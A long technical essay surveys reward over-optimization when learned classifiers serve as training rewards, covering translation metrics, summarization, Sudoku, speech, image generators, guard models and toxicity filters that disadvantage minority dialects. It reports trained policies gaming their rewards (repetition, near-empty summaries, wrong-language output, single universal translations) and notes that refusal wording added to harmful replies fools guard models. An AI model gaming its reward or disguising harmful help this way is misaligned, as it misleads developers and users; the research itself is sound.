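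Training the translator to score higher on BLEURT raised its average score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. But its translations of passages longer than 180 source tokens became increasingly repetitive. One starts coherently and ends by repeating "and then, you know".

The researchers measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the same translation. In human translations of the long passages, this share averaged 12 per cent. BLEURT's training data contained 247,157 rated translations, and the share exceeded 40 per cent in only 58 of them. Only about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. The training data therefore contained almost no human ratings of long, repetitive translations.

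During the first 45,000 training steps, BLEURT gave translations of long passages an average score of 42.7 if they had more than 40 per cent repetition and 42.3 if they had less than 20 per cent. The difference is tiny, so the reward hardly encouraged repetition directly, but it did not discourage it either. The policy could therefore become more repetitive while improving whatever BLEURT did measure. The average test score did not show the damage, presumably because few test sentences were that long.

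The third experiment used AgreeSum, a dataset for writing one summary that agrees with every article in a group. The reward came from a classifier trained on human judgments of whether an article supported a summary. The classifier was 79 per cent accurate on held-out examples, and the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. After reinforcement learning, more than 90 per cent of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

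This result is harder to interpret than the Sudoku result. A two-token summary contains almost nothing that could be false, so even a perfect test of whether the source supports the summary might pass it. The policy may have found another way to earn reward by saying less. Covariate shift made the problem worse in one respect, because the raters never saw a near-empty summary that they could reject.

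*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that over-optimization is difficult to detect without labels for the text the policy currently generates. It suggests tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point, or how much several reward models disagree. Disagreement between off-the-shelf classifiers may be a weak signal if they were trained on the same text. Detoxify, a popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so the two could easily give the same wrong score.

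### Length, cut-off words and other languages

Some mismatches between a classifier and the text it scores are more ordinary, such as Perspective's limit of 501 characters. At about six characters per English word, including the space, that covers roughly the first 85 words. In Becker and colleagues' dataset, GPT-OSS's replies averaged 92 words, even with a cap of 256 tokens. Perspective would not have scored the end of a typical reply, so a harmless opening paragraph would have been enough to hide harmful text after it.

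The limit also undermines rewards for individual sentences. Wu and colleagues rewarded each new sentence by the change it made to Perspective's score. Once a text passes 501 characters, Perspective scores the same opening with or without the newest sentence, so every later sentence gets a reward of zero, whatever it contains.

A character limit often cuts a word short, so that "assassin" becomes "ass". A classifier trained on complete comments has seen few such fragments. One fragment probably makes little difference to the score of a 500-character text, but fragments could matter more in steering, where the classifier scores unfinished text after every token and many tokens are only parts of words.

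Errors are larger in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the Hindi insult earns 0.90 and the English one 0.03. A policy trained on conversations in both languages would have a strong incentive to stop insulting people in English but very little to stop in Hindi. In German the error is reversed. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so training would penalize harmless German more than harmless English. An average over all languages could look good in both cases.

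### Holding the policy near its starting point

The usual defence is the KL penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes its main purpose as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. This makes sense for the reward models in that paper, which were trained on the starting model's outputs. In a simple two-dimensional example, such a model was accurate at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose before it declined.

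The penalty limits drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs is a bad text that scores well. As with refusals, the penalty for writing only such texts is small. With β at 0.05, it is 0.05 × log(1,000), or about 0.35, so the policy gets a higher net reward from these texts if they score more than 0.35 above its usual output.

Some faults incur an even smaller penalty because the starting model already tends towards them. Pang and colleagues found that repetition remained a problem with BLEURT even when they used a large penalty weight β. They also note that models trained by imitation often give repetitive text a high probability, which would explain why penalising departures from such a model did not remove the repetition. They warn that developers need a separate evaluator to choose β, since they can't tell from the reward alone when the policy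 has gone too far.

The penalty does nothing about the initial shift, as the experiment with refusals illustrates. Lee and colleagues gave more reward to prompts to which their reference model assigned high probability, which also keeps a policy close to ordinary text. One of the methods they compared used an explicit KL penalty, but the policies trained with both methods still exploited LFTW because the errors were in its scores for another model's replies.

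Ackermann and colleagues propose correcting the reward model as the policy drifts. They retrain it on the original labelled examples but give each example a weight:

weight = probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model

They weight each comparison between two texts by the product of the texts' weights. Examples that resemble the policy's current output therefore count for more, without any new labels. They also move the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time they retrain. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent after ordinary training. In a separate single-run comparison, moving the anchor without reweighting produced about two-thirds of the gain.

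This correction is poorly suited to an off-the-shelf classifier. Its denominator is the probability of writing each training example, and nobody knows how likely forum users were to write a particular comment. Even a good estimate wouldn't make up for missing training examples. If half of a translator's output became highly repetitive, half of the total weight would fall on the 58 repetitive translations in BLEURT's data.

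Another approach, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training. In its experiments, this sped up training and improved results on an evaluation set. For the initial shift, the ToxicChat results suggest that a few thousand labelled examples similar to the text the classifier will score can help more than a much larger set of dissimilar ones. All of these methods require retraining the classifier, with access to its weights. That rules out a service like Perspective and gives up much of the saving from using an existing classifier.

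## Rare scoring errors that optimization makes common

A classifier can be accurate on the kind of text a policy writes and still be a bad training target. Accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs in ordinary text, but optimization favours the outputs with the highest scores. If the classifier greatly overrates a bad output, training therefore makes that output more common. Underrating a good output does little harm, because the policy can get a high reward for another good one.

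### How selection multiplies an error

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever at least one of the n samples is bad, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If a classifier is right about 999 outputs in 1,000 but scores the remaining bad ones above every good one, best-of-n returns a bad output 1.6 per cent of the time for n = 16, 23 per cent for n = 256 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000. If the bad outputs had the same spread of scores as the good ones, best-of-n would return them one time in 1,000 at any n. The damage therefore depends on where the errors fall in the ranking, which accuracy doesn't measure.

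Fine-tuning on the winners compounds the effect. Suppose the policy generates eight candidates per prompt in each round and learns to reproduce the highest-scoring ones exactly. One round is then equivalent to best-of-8 from the starting model, two rounds to best-of-64, and so on.

| Rounds | Bad outputs if 1 in 1,000 at the start | Bad outputs if 1 in 100,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
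| 2 | 6.2% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 28% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 93% |

Someone who read 50 outputs after the first round would probably find nothing wrong, but three rounds later almost all the outputs would be bad. The last column shows that eliminating 99 per cent of the overrated outputs delays the collapse by only about two rounds. Real fine-tuning moves a policy only part of the way towards the winners, so the number of rounds shouldn't be taken literally.

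### Five hundred false labels

Pang and colleagues used another version of their Sudoku task to test the effect of a few wrong labels. The classifier's training data had 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but 500 of the "valid" grids, 0.05 per cent of all the grids, broke the rules. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

The classifier was 99.3 per cent accurate on its test set, but it also passed every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. The test set couldn't reveal this error because it came from the same collection as the training data. Any grids ending in 7 had the same false label in both, so passing them counted as correct.

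During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of the generator's grids that were valid never reached 15 per cent. About 85 per cent of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1 per cent of the correct answers. The researchers also trained a generator to imitate the 500,000 "valid" grids, including the false ones, and 74.7 per cent of that generator's grids were valid. Imitation gives a rare mistake about as much weight as it has in the data, whereas reinforcement learning can spread it to most of the output.

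In a second experiment, all the labels were correct. The classifier learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. Of the invalid grids, 99.9 per cent happened to repeat a digit in the last nine places, so checking for that repeat was enough to classify nearly every grid. The classifier reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. In the first 1,500 training steps, the generator produced about 133,000 grids without such a repeat, and 92.8 per cent of them were invalid. These invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for the valid ones, so a generator could earn almost the full reward by avoiding one kind of repetition.

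### Ellipses and the word "conduct"

Pang and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in real data. They used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked serious errors, up to five per translation. A model learned to predict whether each token lay outside the marked errors, and its prediction served as that token's reward.

The experts had found no error in 98.3 per cent of the ellipses ("..."), because translators mostly use ellipses where they belong. The scorer therefore learned to give an ellipsis almost full reward wherever it appeared. By the end of training, more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained one.

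In another run, the favoured token was "conduct". It made up only 0.01 per cent of the tokens in the data, and about 95 per cent of its uses were free of marked errors. When a source sentence reported that 66 countries had found evidence of Zika transmission by mosquitoes, the policy produced a sentence saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, the phrase "in accordance with" became common instead.

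Pang and colleagues detected the problem by reading the translations and by checking BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. BLEU was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 during it. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 did not prevent the failure. They suspect that banning particular words would only lead the policy to others, perhaps ones harder to notice.

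### Padded and wrong-language translations

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, studied this problem in borrowed quality estimation models. Their training loop, RAFT, closely resembles the calculation above. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight translations of each of 1,024 source sentences. The quality estimation model scored the translations, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the top-scoring one for each sentence.

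They ran this loop in 12 settings, combining three quality estimation models, two policies and two sets of languages. The policies were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model. Both were trained on human translations before the loop began. The high-resource set paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource set paired Ukrainian with English and Czech.

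In one example, the quality estimation model used as the reward scored two bad translations above a correct one. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. The same translation followed by five invented tips on responsible drinking scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. The human ratings used to train the model probably covered few translations like these.

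Such errors were rare at first and could stay rare until late in training, then surge. With the quality estimation model COMET-QE-DA as the reward, over-optimization appeared in three of four settings, where BLEURT scores fell while the reward kept rising. The problem also appeared with the other two quality estimation models.

The worst case was NLLB on the low-resource languages. The table gives scores on the test set before RAFT, after RAFT, and after a repaired version that adds simple rules. COMET, like BLEURT, uses a human reference.

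| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEURT with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

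When the researchers read the outputs, they found many translations in the wrong language, but the average COMET score alone would have suggested that training helped. COMET fell in two translation directions, but a 16.5-point rise for Czech to Ukrainian outweighed this. COMET and the quality estimation models are similar, and their training data probably overlap because both rely on human ratings from the WMT contests. A metric can therefore share the reward's mistakes even if it uses a human reference and was not used in training.

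The result also depended on the policy. With the same reward and languages, LLaMA's average BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without any repair. A kind of output that the reward overrates does little harm if the policy rarely produces it, so a reward that worked for one model may fail with another.

### Rules that reject known errors

He et al. repaired the reward with two checks. A translation failed if the ratio of its length to the source's fell outside a set range, or if a language detector didn't identify the target language. They subtracted an infinite penalty from the scores of failing translations so that the loop would not select them over acceptable ones. In the worst setting, this raised BLEURT to 65.9, above its level before RAFT. The reward rose more slowly than without the checks, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT improved.

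Because automatic metrics had already proved misleading, professional translators compared the repaired LLaMA policy with its starting point on English and Chinese. They judged the repaired policy's translations at least as good in 92.5 per cent of cases into Chinese and 87.3 per cent into English. The test didn't cover the low-resource languages where training had collapsed.

The rules catch only the errors that developers anticipated. A translation that changes a name, reverses a claim or invents a detail passes both checks if it has a normal length and is in the right language. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little text, and these are often the languages for which developers most want to train without human translations.

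### One hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found single outputs that BLEURT scores highly whatever the correct translation is. They trained translation models on six metrics in turn. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidates, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

Training an English-to-German translation model with BLEURT as the reward raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent and lowered its BLEU score by 100 per cent. The model had learned to translate many different sentences as the same garbled German review praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the reference translation was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced the review 689 times and a version that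 differed by one capital letter another 386 times, which together made up more than a third of its translations.

Hotel reviews were common in the translation model's training data, so the model could easily write similar sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences leniently for a related reason, since its training data drew on similar collections. BARTScore, another metric, rates text using a language model's probabilities and tends to favour predictable text. Training with BARTScore in the other translation direction produced long strings of "Mallorca!".

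Other metrics collapsed along with BLEU, which made the failure easy to detect. Counting repeated outputs would have worked too, without any reference translations. If pᵢ is the share of the output taken up by the i-th distinct translation, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For 3,003 sentences, the entropy is highest when every translation is different, at log₂(3,003), or 11.55. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55, and the BLEURT-trained model's translations had an entropy of 6.58.

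Yan and colleagues found two repairs that worked. One was to mix the BLEURT objective with ordinary training on human translations, giving each roughly half the weight. The other was to combine BLEURT with a second metric, either COMET or the word-matching metric BERTScore, which returned the entropy to 11.55. A combined reward helps when the second metric gives low scores to the outputs that the first overrates, but not when both overrate the same outputs.

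BLEURT can be a good target. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), training on an earlier version of BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by more than 10 per cent for translation into English from four languages. BLEU fell, but human raters found that the translations conveyed more of the source's meaning. Yan and colleagues' training runs with BLEURT were also stable for translation into English. A modest fall in BLEU is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the misplaced ellipses and nonsensical uses of "conduct" are stronger evidence of harm than the loss of two BLEU points.

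### Newer translation metrics

Better metrics have not eliminated these errors. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined two strong recent metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, but both metrics scored a Korean translation above a Chinese one. The Korean translation got 97.9 on xCOMET and −2.36 on MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0, while the Chinese one got 90.0 and −2.91. The Chinese translation was a weak comparison because it gave its text twice, but the Korean one should still have scored near the bottom. MetricX gave its highest score in this example, −2.05, to a Chinese version with added content, which xCOMET scored lower, at 81.1.

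Reinforcement learning on such scores made the errors more common. In some language directions, the model ended up simply repeating the source sentence, which earned a perfect score. Liu and colleagues repaired the reward as follows:

r = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language
r = MetricX score + 20 × F1 otherwise

Here F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. An embedding model pairs words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the translation's word count, so padding lowers it. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the source's word count, so omissions lower it.

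This repair introduced another loophole. Words copied from the source match perfectly, so the word-matching score can encourage translations that mix two languages, and the language detector often missed such mixtures. The researchers added a second detector that finds the foreign segments and removes them before scoring. With the full reward, their best model beat LLaMAX, a strong earlier model of the same size, across 1,414 language directions. The evaluation used human judgments, BLEU scores, and learned metrics. The learned metrics had the same weakness as the reward, so the researchers had to give every wrong-language translation the minimum score on them.

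Some combined rewards work without such rules. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues averaged CometKiwi with a sentence-similarity score and improved translation into all 13 languages they tested, as measured by character overlap with human translations. The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.53), so each could often compensate for the other's errors. They suspected reward hacking in one case, Yoruba with the larger of their two models, but the changes there could easily be noise, since overlap rose by only 0.12 points and a version of COMET fell by 0.006.

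*RIVAL* (2025) lists further defences, including adversarial training of the reward model, caps on the reward and "trip-wire" signals that prompt someone to intervene. For translation, the entropy of the outputs and the share of outputs in the wrong language would both work as trip-wires and take little compute to measure.

### Clicks in emotional speech

The problem extends beyond text. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a speech synthesizer, CosyVoice2, to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful, using rewards from a model that recognizes emotion in speech. The training method, DiffRO, passes gradients from this scorer back to the synthesizer. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the samples' scores, whereas these gradients also show how to change each part of the sound to raise the score. This makes training efficient but also makes the scorer's errors easier to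 exploit.

The synthesizer learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", which the scorer misclassified as emotion. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances from each system on a scale from 1 to 5 to measure the effect.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained on the original scorer | 3.65 | 3.61 |
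| Trained on the retrained scorer | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Training on the original scorer made speech sound more emotional but less natural than fine-tuning did. The loss of naturalness is uncertain, because the 3.61 has a margin of error of 0.13. The clicks are better evidence that the synthesizer was exploiting the scorer.

The researchers retrained the scorer on 10,000 labelled recordings instead of adding a rule against clicks. They used three techniques meant to make it harder to fool. Label smoothing makes each label slightly uncertain, so that a recording labelled "angry" counts as 92 per cent angry and 2 per cent each of the other four emotions. This discourages extreme confidence. Mixup overlays part of one recording on another and blends their labels, so that small changes in sound produce gradual changes in the score. Adversarial training alters the scorer's internal representation of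 a recording in the direction that most increases its error, then trains the scorer to give the right answer anyway.

The retrained scorer gave the best results on both measures. Part of the improvement may come from the extra labelled data, since the recordings were of the same speaker the synthesizer was imitating. On three other collections of emotional speech, the scorer's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.0%, from 50.9% to 54.8% and from 64.4% to 81.7%. It still misclassified many recordings, but its remaining errors were apparently harder for the synthesizer to exploit.

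### Refusal wording as proof of safety

Guard models can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety because of how developers collect their training data. Safe replies to harmful requests often come from models that refuse, and unsafe replies from models that comply. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals among its replies to harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Each label may well be right, but the data gives a guard model no examples of replies that combine the wording of a refusal with harmful content.

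The researchers tested nine guard models by adding refusal wording to otherwise unchanged harmful replies. They counted how often at least one of three phrases changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". In the main test, this happened for 37.7 per cent of harmful replies with WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, compared with 0.7 per cent when neutral sentences were added. For two guard models trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it, the figures for refusal wording were 5.6 and 4.9 per cent, close to those for neutral sentences. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added safe replies of other kinds, such as explaining a risk or offering different help. This may explain the lower figures, though the models differ in other ways too.

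Nobody trained a policy against the classifiers in this test. But a reward that combines a guard model's verdict with a helpfulness score could train a policy to pair refusal wording with harmful help, since such a reply could score well on both. The same shortcut could also skew evaluations that use a guard model as the judge. WildGuard rated Qwen's hybrid policy much safer than a general language model did, perhaps partly because WildGuard relied too much on refusal wording.

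Feng and colleagues repaired the guard models without changing their weights. They identified the internal components that drove the wrong verdicts, between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the total, and switched them off. Across seven guard models, the average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, while F1 on unaltered replies barely changed (from 75.3 to 75.0). The repair also worked on other datasets and when the wording appeared elsewhere in the reply. However, the main tests used the same three phrases as the examples that guided the repair, so they provide little evidence about other wordings.

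### Saturated colours and extra limbs

Developers of image generators also use off-the-shelf scorers as rewards, including models that predict which pictures people like and detectors that check whether the requested objects are present. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several of these rewards. Training on HPS, a preference model, made the images vivid and oversaturated. Training on Grounding DINO, an object detector, made the scenes simpler and centred them on the requested objects. Under every reward, some images had distorted rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

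The researchers detected the problem by looking at the images and tracking several scorers at once. The trained reward rose while scores for other qualities often fell. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such a flaw. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, which is close to chance. Aesthetic Score, another popular scorer, did so in only 42 per cent. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The errors were common because the scorers could barely detect this whole class of flaws, and their good agreement with human taste on ordinary images had concealed this.

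To repair the reward, Hong and colleagues added a second scorer. They asked an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts and used its probability of answering "no" as the score. They improved the question's wording with an automatic search that used about 200 example images. The scorer then scored the clean image higher in 80 per cent of pairs. With the seven-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4o's average realism rating was 0.547 before training, 0.475 after training on HPS alone and 0.661 after training on both scorers. The beauty rating fell from 0.653 with HPS alone to 0.582 with both, partly because the colours were less exaggerated. With the one-billion-parameter generator, HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and adding the second scorer raised it to 0.576.

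Over-optimization can occur even when the generator stays fixed. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes an experiment that adjusted only the random noise from which the generator makes each picture. Raising Aesthetic Score this way lowered two held-out quality scores and produced cartoon-like artifacts. A penalty that kept the noise close to Gaussian prevented this.

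*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on reinforcement learning for images, video and sound, and describes several other fixes. GARDO penalizes outputs for which the reward model is uncertain. This helps only if the reward model is uncertain when it is wrong, and the mislabelled Sudokus show that a classifier can be confidently wrong. RewardDance uses a model that writes an evaluation before giving a score, which seems to make the reward harder to exploit.

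DDRL, which its developers tested with more than a million hours of computing and 10,000 human evaluations, anchors the generator to real data. It reverses the usual KL penalty by averaging over real examples instead of the policy's own outputs, so the policy is penalized if it stops producing such examples. If a share s of the output is high-scoring junk and the rest matches the real data, the divergence is −log(1 − s). That is 0.11 when a tenth of the output is junk, 0.69 when half is and 4.6 when 99 per cent is. The penalty strongly discourages a complete collapse, but a policy can still fill a small part of its output with junk and incur only a small penalty.

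## Toxicity classifiers as both training tool and yardstick

A classifier that underrates good outputs does more harm when those outputs share a subject or dialect, because the policy learns to avoid that subject or dialect. Toxicity classifiers make this kind of error. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic.

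*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traces such errors to the labelled data. Crowd workers often don't know African American English and mistake it for rudeness. Abuse also often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in comments correctly labelled toxic. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by treating these words as evidence of toxicity, even if every label is right.

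Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a toxicity score of 0.1 and a version that mentions a gay person a score of 0.3. If the reward is 1 minus the score and β is 0.05, the optimal policy lowers the probability of the second version relative to the first by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, compared with the starting model.

The same classifier can't reveal this damage. Its score s for an output is the real toxicity t plus an error e:

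s = t + e

Training lowers the classifier's average toxicity score, either by making the text less toxic, by removing harmless text that the classifier scores too high, or both. Measuring the result with the same classifier shows only the combined effect. The average also covers only what the policy still writes, so it doesn't reflect the subjects the policy has dropped.

### Filtering and steering with toxicity scores

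The most thorough study of this problem is from 2021. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used filtering and steering, not reinforcement learning. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three methods:

- They scored C4 with Perspective and trained new models on the documents below a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.
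- They filtered the model's outputs with a second toxicity classifier. The system sampled up to four continuations of each prompt and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- They steered the model with PPLM, which adjusts its internal representations while it writes.

For the test, each system generated 25 continuations of every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Systems that used PPLM did this for only 10,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

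| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87 | 44 |
| PPLM | 76 | 25 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41 | 17 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 |
| Data filter and output filter | 8 | 1 |
| All three methods | 8 | 1 |

Average human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the models less toxic. For each system assessed, annotators rated 300 continuations, with at least three people rating each one. The researchers deliberately included many high-scoring continuations, then reweighted the results to correct for this.

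But the remaining high scores were much less reliable than before. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, the annotators found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and after the strongest interventions most were false alarms. The evidence is thin for the most heavily treated system, which produced only three continuations in that range for the annotators to rate.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If a tenth of a model's outputs are toxic, about 10 per cent of the flagged outputs are false alarms. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.5 per cent, false alarms make up 71 per cent of the flagged outputs, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed. Further training on its scores would then mostly remove harmless text.

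The published false alarms suggest what that text would be. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons that mentioned "spiccato", a bowing technique. Five of the seven examples in one list contain a word that begins with the same four letters as an ethnic slur, which probably explains their scores. Another list has false alarms on text that mentions identity groups, such as one recommending a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", which scored 0.80.

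In the standard model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of all continuations and 4.1 per cent of those flagged as toxic (scoring above 0.5). Continuations with the word were therefore flagged nearly six times as often as the average. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the word appeared in 30.2 per cent of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" was 3.9 per cent for the standard model and 11.7 per cent for the filtered one. The filtered model didn't necessarily write about gay people or Muslims more often, since it had far fewer flagged continuations in total. One of the researchers roughly checked 50 continuations and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent toxic and 34 per cent unclear.

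Welbl and colleagues also note that their thresholds were much lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. Jigsaw had worked to reduce Perspective's bias mainly at high scores. A moderator who acts only above 0.7 benefits from that work, but a filter at 0.05 discards many documents on which the classifier is only uncertain. A reward of 1 minus the score has a similar problem, because lowering the score from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the reward as much as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7.

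### What the filtered models lost

To find out what filtering had removed, the researchers measured each model's loss on existing text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each actual next token, so a higher loss means worse prediction. Filtering at 0.05 worsened the 1.4-billion-parameter model's overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the web pages that Perspective scored as least toxic, which means it gave the correct token about 16 per cent less probability. On pages scoring 0.5 or more, its loss rose by 0.9, or about 59 per cent less probability for the correct token.

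Filtering toxic text out of the training data is partly meant to raise the model's loss on such text, but it also makes the model slightly less useful for detecting toxicity. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal representations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the standard model.

Filtering also raised the loss on harmless text, which is harder to defend, and created disparities that the standard model did not have. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. On sentences about ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted those sentences best.

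The standard model already had a higher loss on tweets that a statistical model had classified as African American English than on those classified as white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), probably because African American English made up only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents. Filtering raised the loss on both sets and widened the gap. Perspective's scores help to explain this, since it gave 27.9 per cent of the African American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4 per cent of the others.

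The researchers then used the tweets as prompts. The first two columns show the percentage of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. The last two show the average toxicity rating from human raters, on a scale of 0 to 1, based on 100 continuations per cell.

| Model | Perspective, African American English | Perspective, white-aligned English | Human rating, African American English | Human rating, white-aligned English |
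|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72 | 59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 22 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored both models' text as more toxic when they were responding to African American English. The human ratings showed no such gap, but their standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 mean they could have missed a difference of several points, and they measured typical continuations rather than the worst of many. Still, a developer with only Perspective's scores might conclude that the filtered model needed more filtering to treat both groups equally, but more filtering would probably make it even worse at predicting African American English.

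### Why a low average loss can hide the harm

Loss can reveal this kind of damage, but a small change in loss doesn't rule it out. Suppose a filter accepts most of a model's texts but accepts any text that mentions a woman with a probability of only ε. If p(x) is the probability that the model writes text x, c(x) is the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z is the overall acceptance rate, the filtered system writes x with probability

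p(x) × c(x) / Z

Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, this can't be lower than ε × p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

With ε at one in 100 million and a text of 500 tokens, the limit is 0.037. The system would almost never mention a woman, yet its loss on articles about women would rise by less than a quarter of the 0.17 that strict data filtering added on the least toxic web pages. The increase is small because the filter rejects a text only once, and the loss averages the effect over all the tokens in the text.

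The bound applies to filtering outputs. Welbl and colleagues argue that filtered training data needs the same caution, because a model that learned perfectly from such data would behave like the original model with an output filter. A large rise in loss for one group is therefore good evidence of harm, but a small rise is weak evidence of safety. Counting how often a system mentions each group in its own writing would immediately show that women are missing.

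### Stronger steering and wider gaps

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 with four methods: PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on non-toxic text (DAPT), and best-of-10 selection with a toxicity classifier. All four used labels from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. The researchers compared dialects using pairs of tweets with the same content in African American English and white-aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the result.

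The study measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Some of the increase came from domain shift, since the methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets. The study may also understate the harm, because it used Perspective to select the harmless tweets and so left out any that Perspective wrongly flagged.

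The gap grew with optimization pressure. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the matching tweets. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowd workers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. All the methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more for the African American English prompts. The detoxified models tended to change the subject. Workers chose GeDi's continuations as better at staying on topic half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones.

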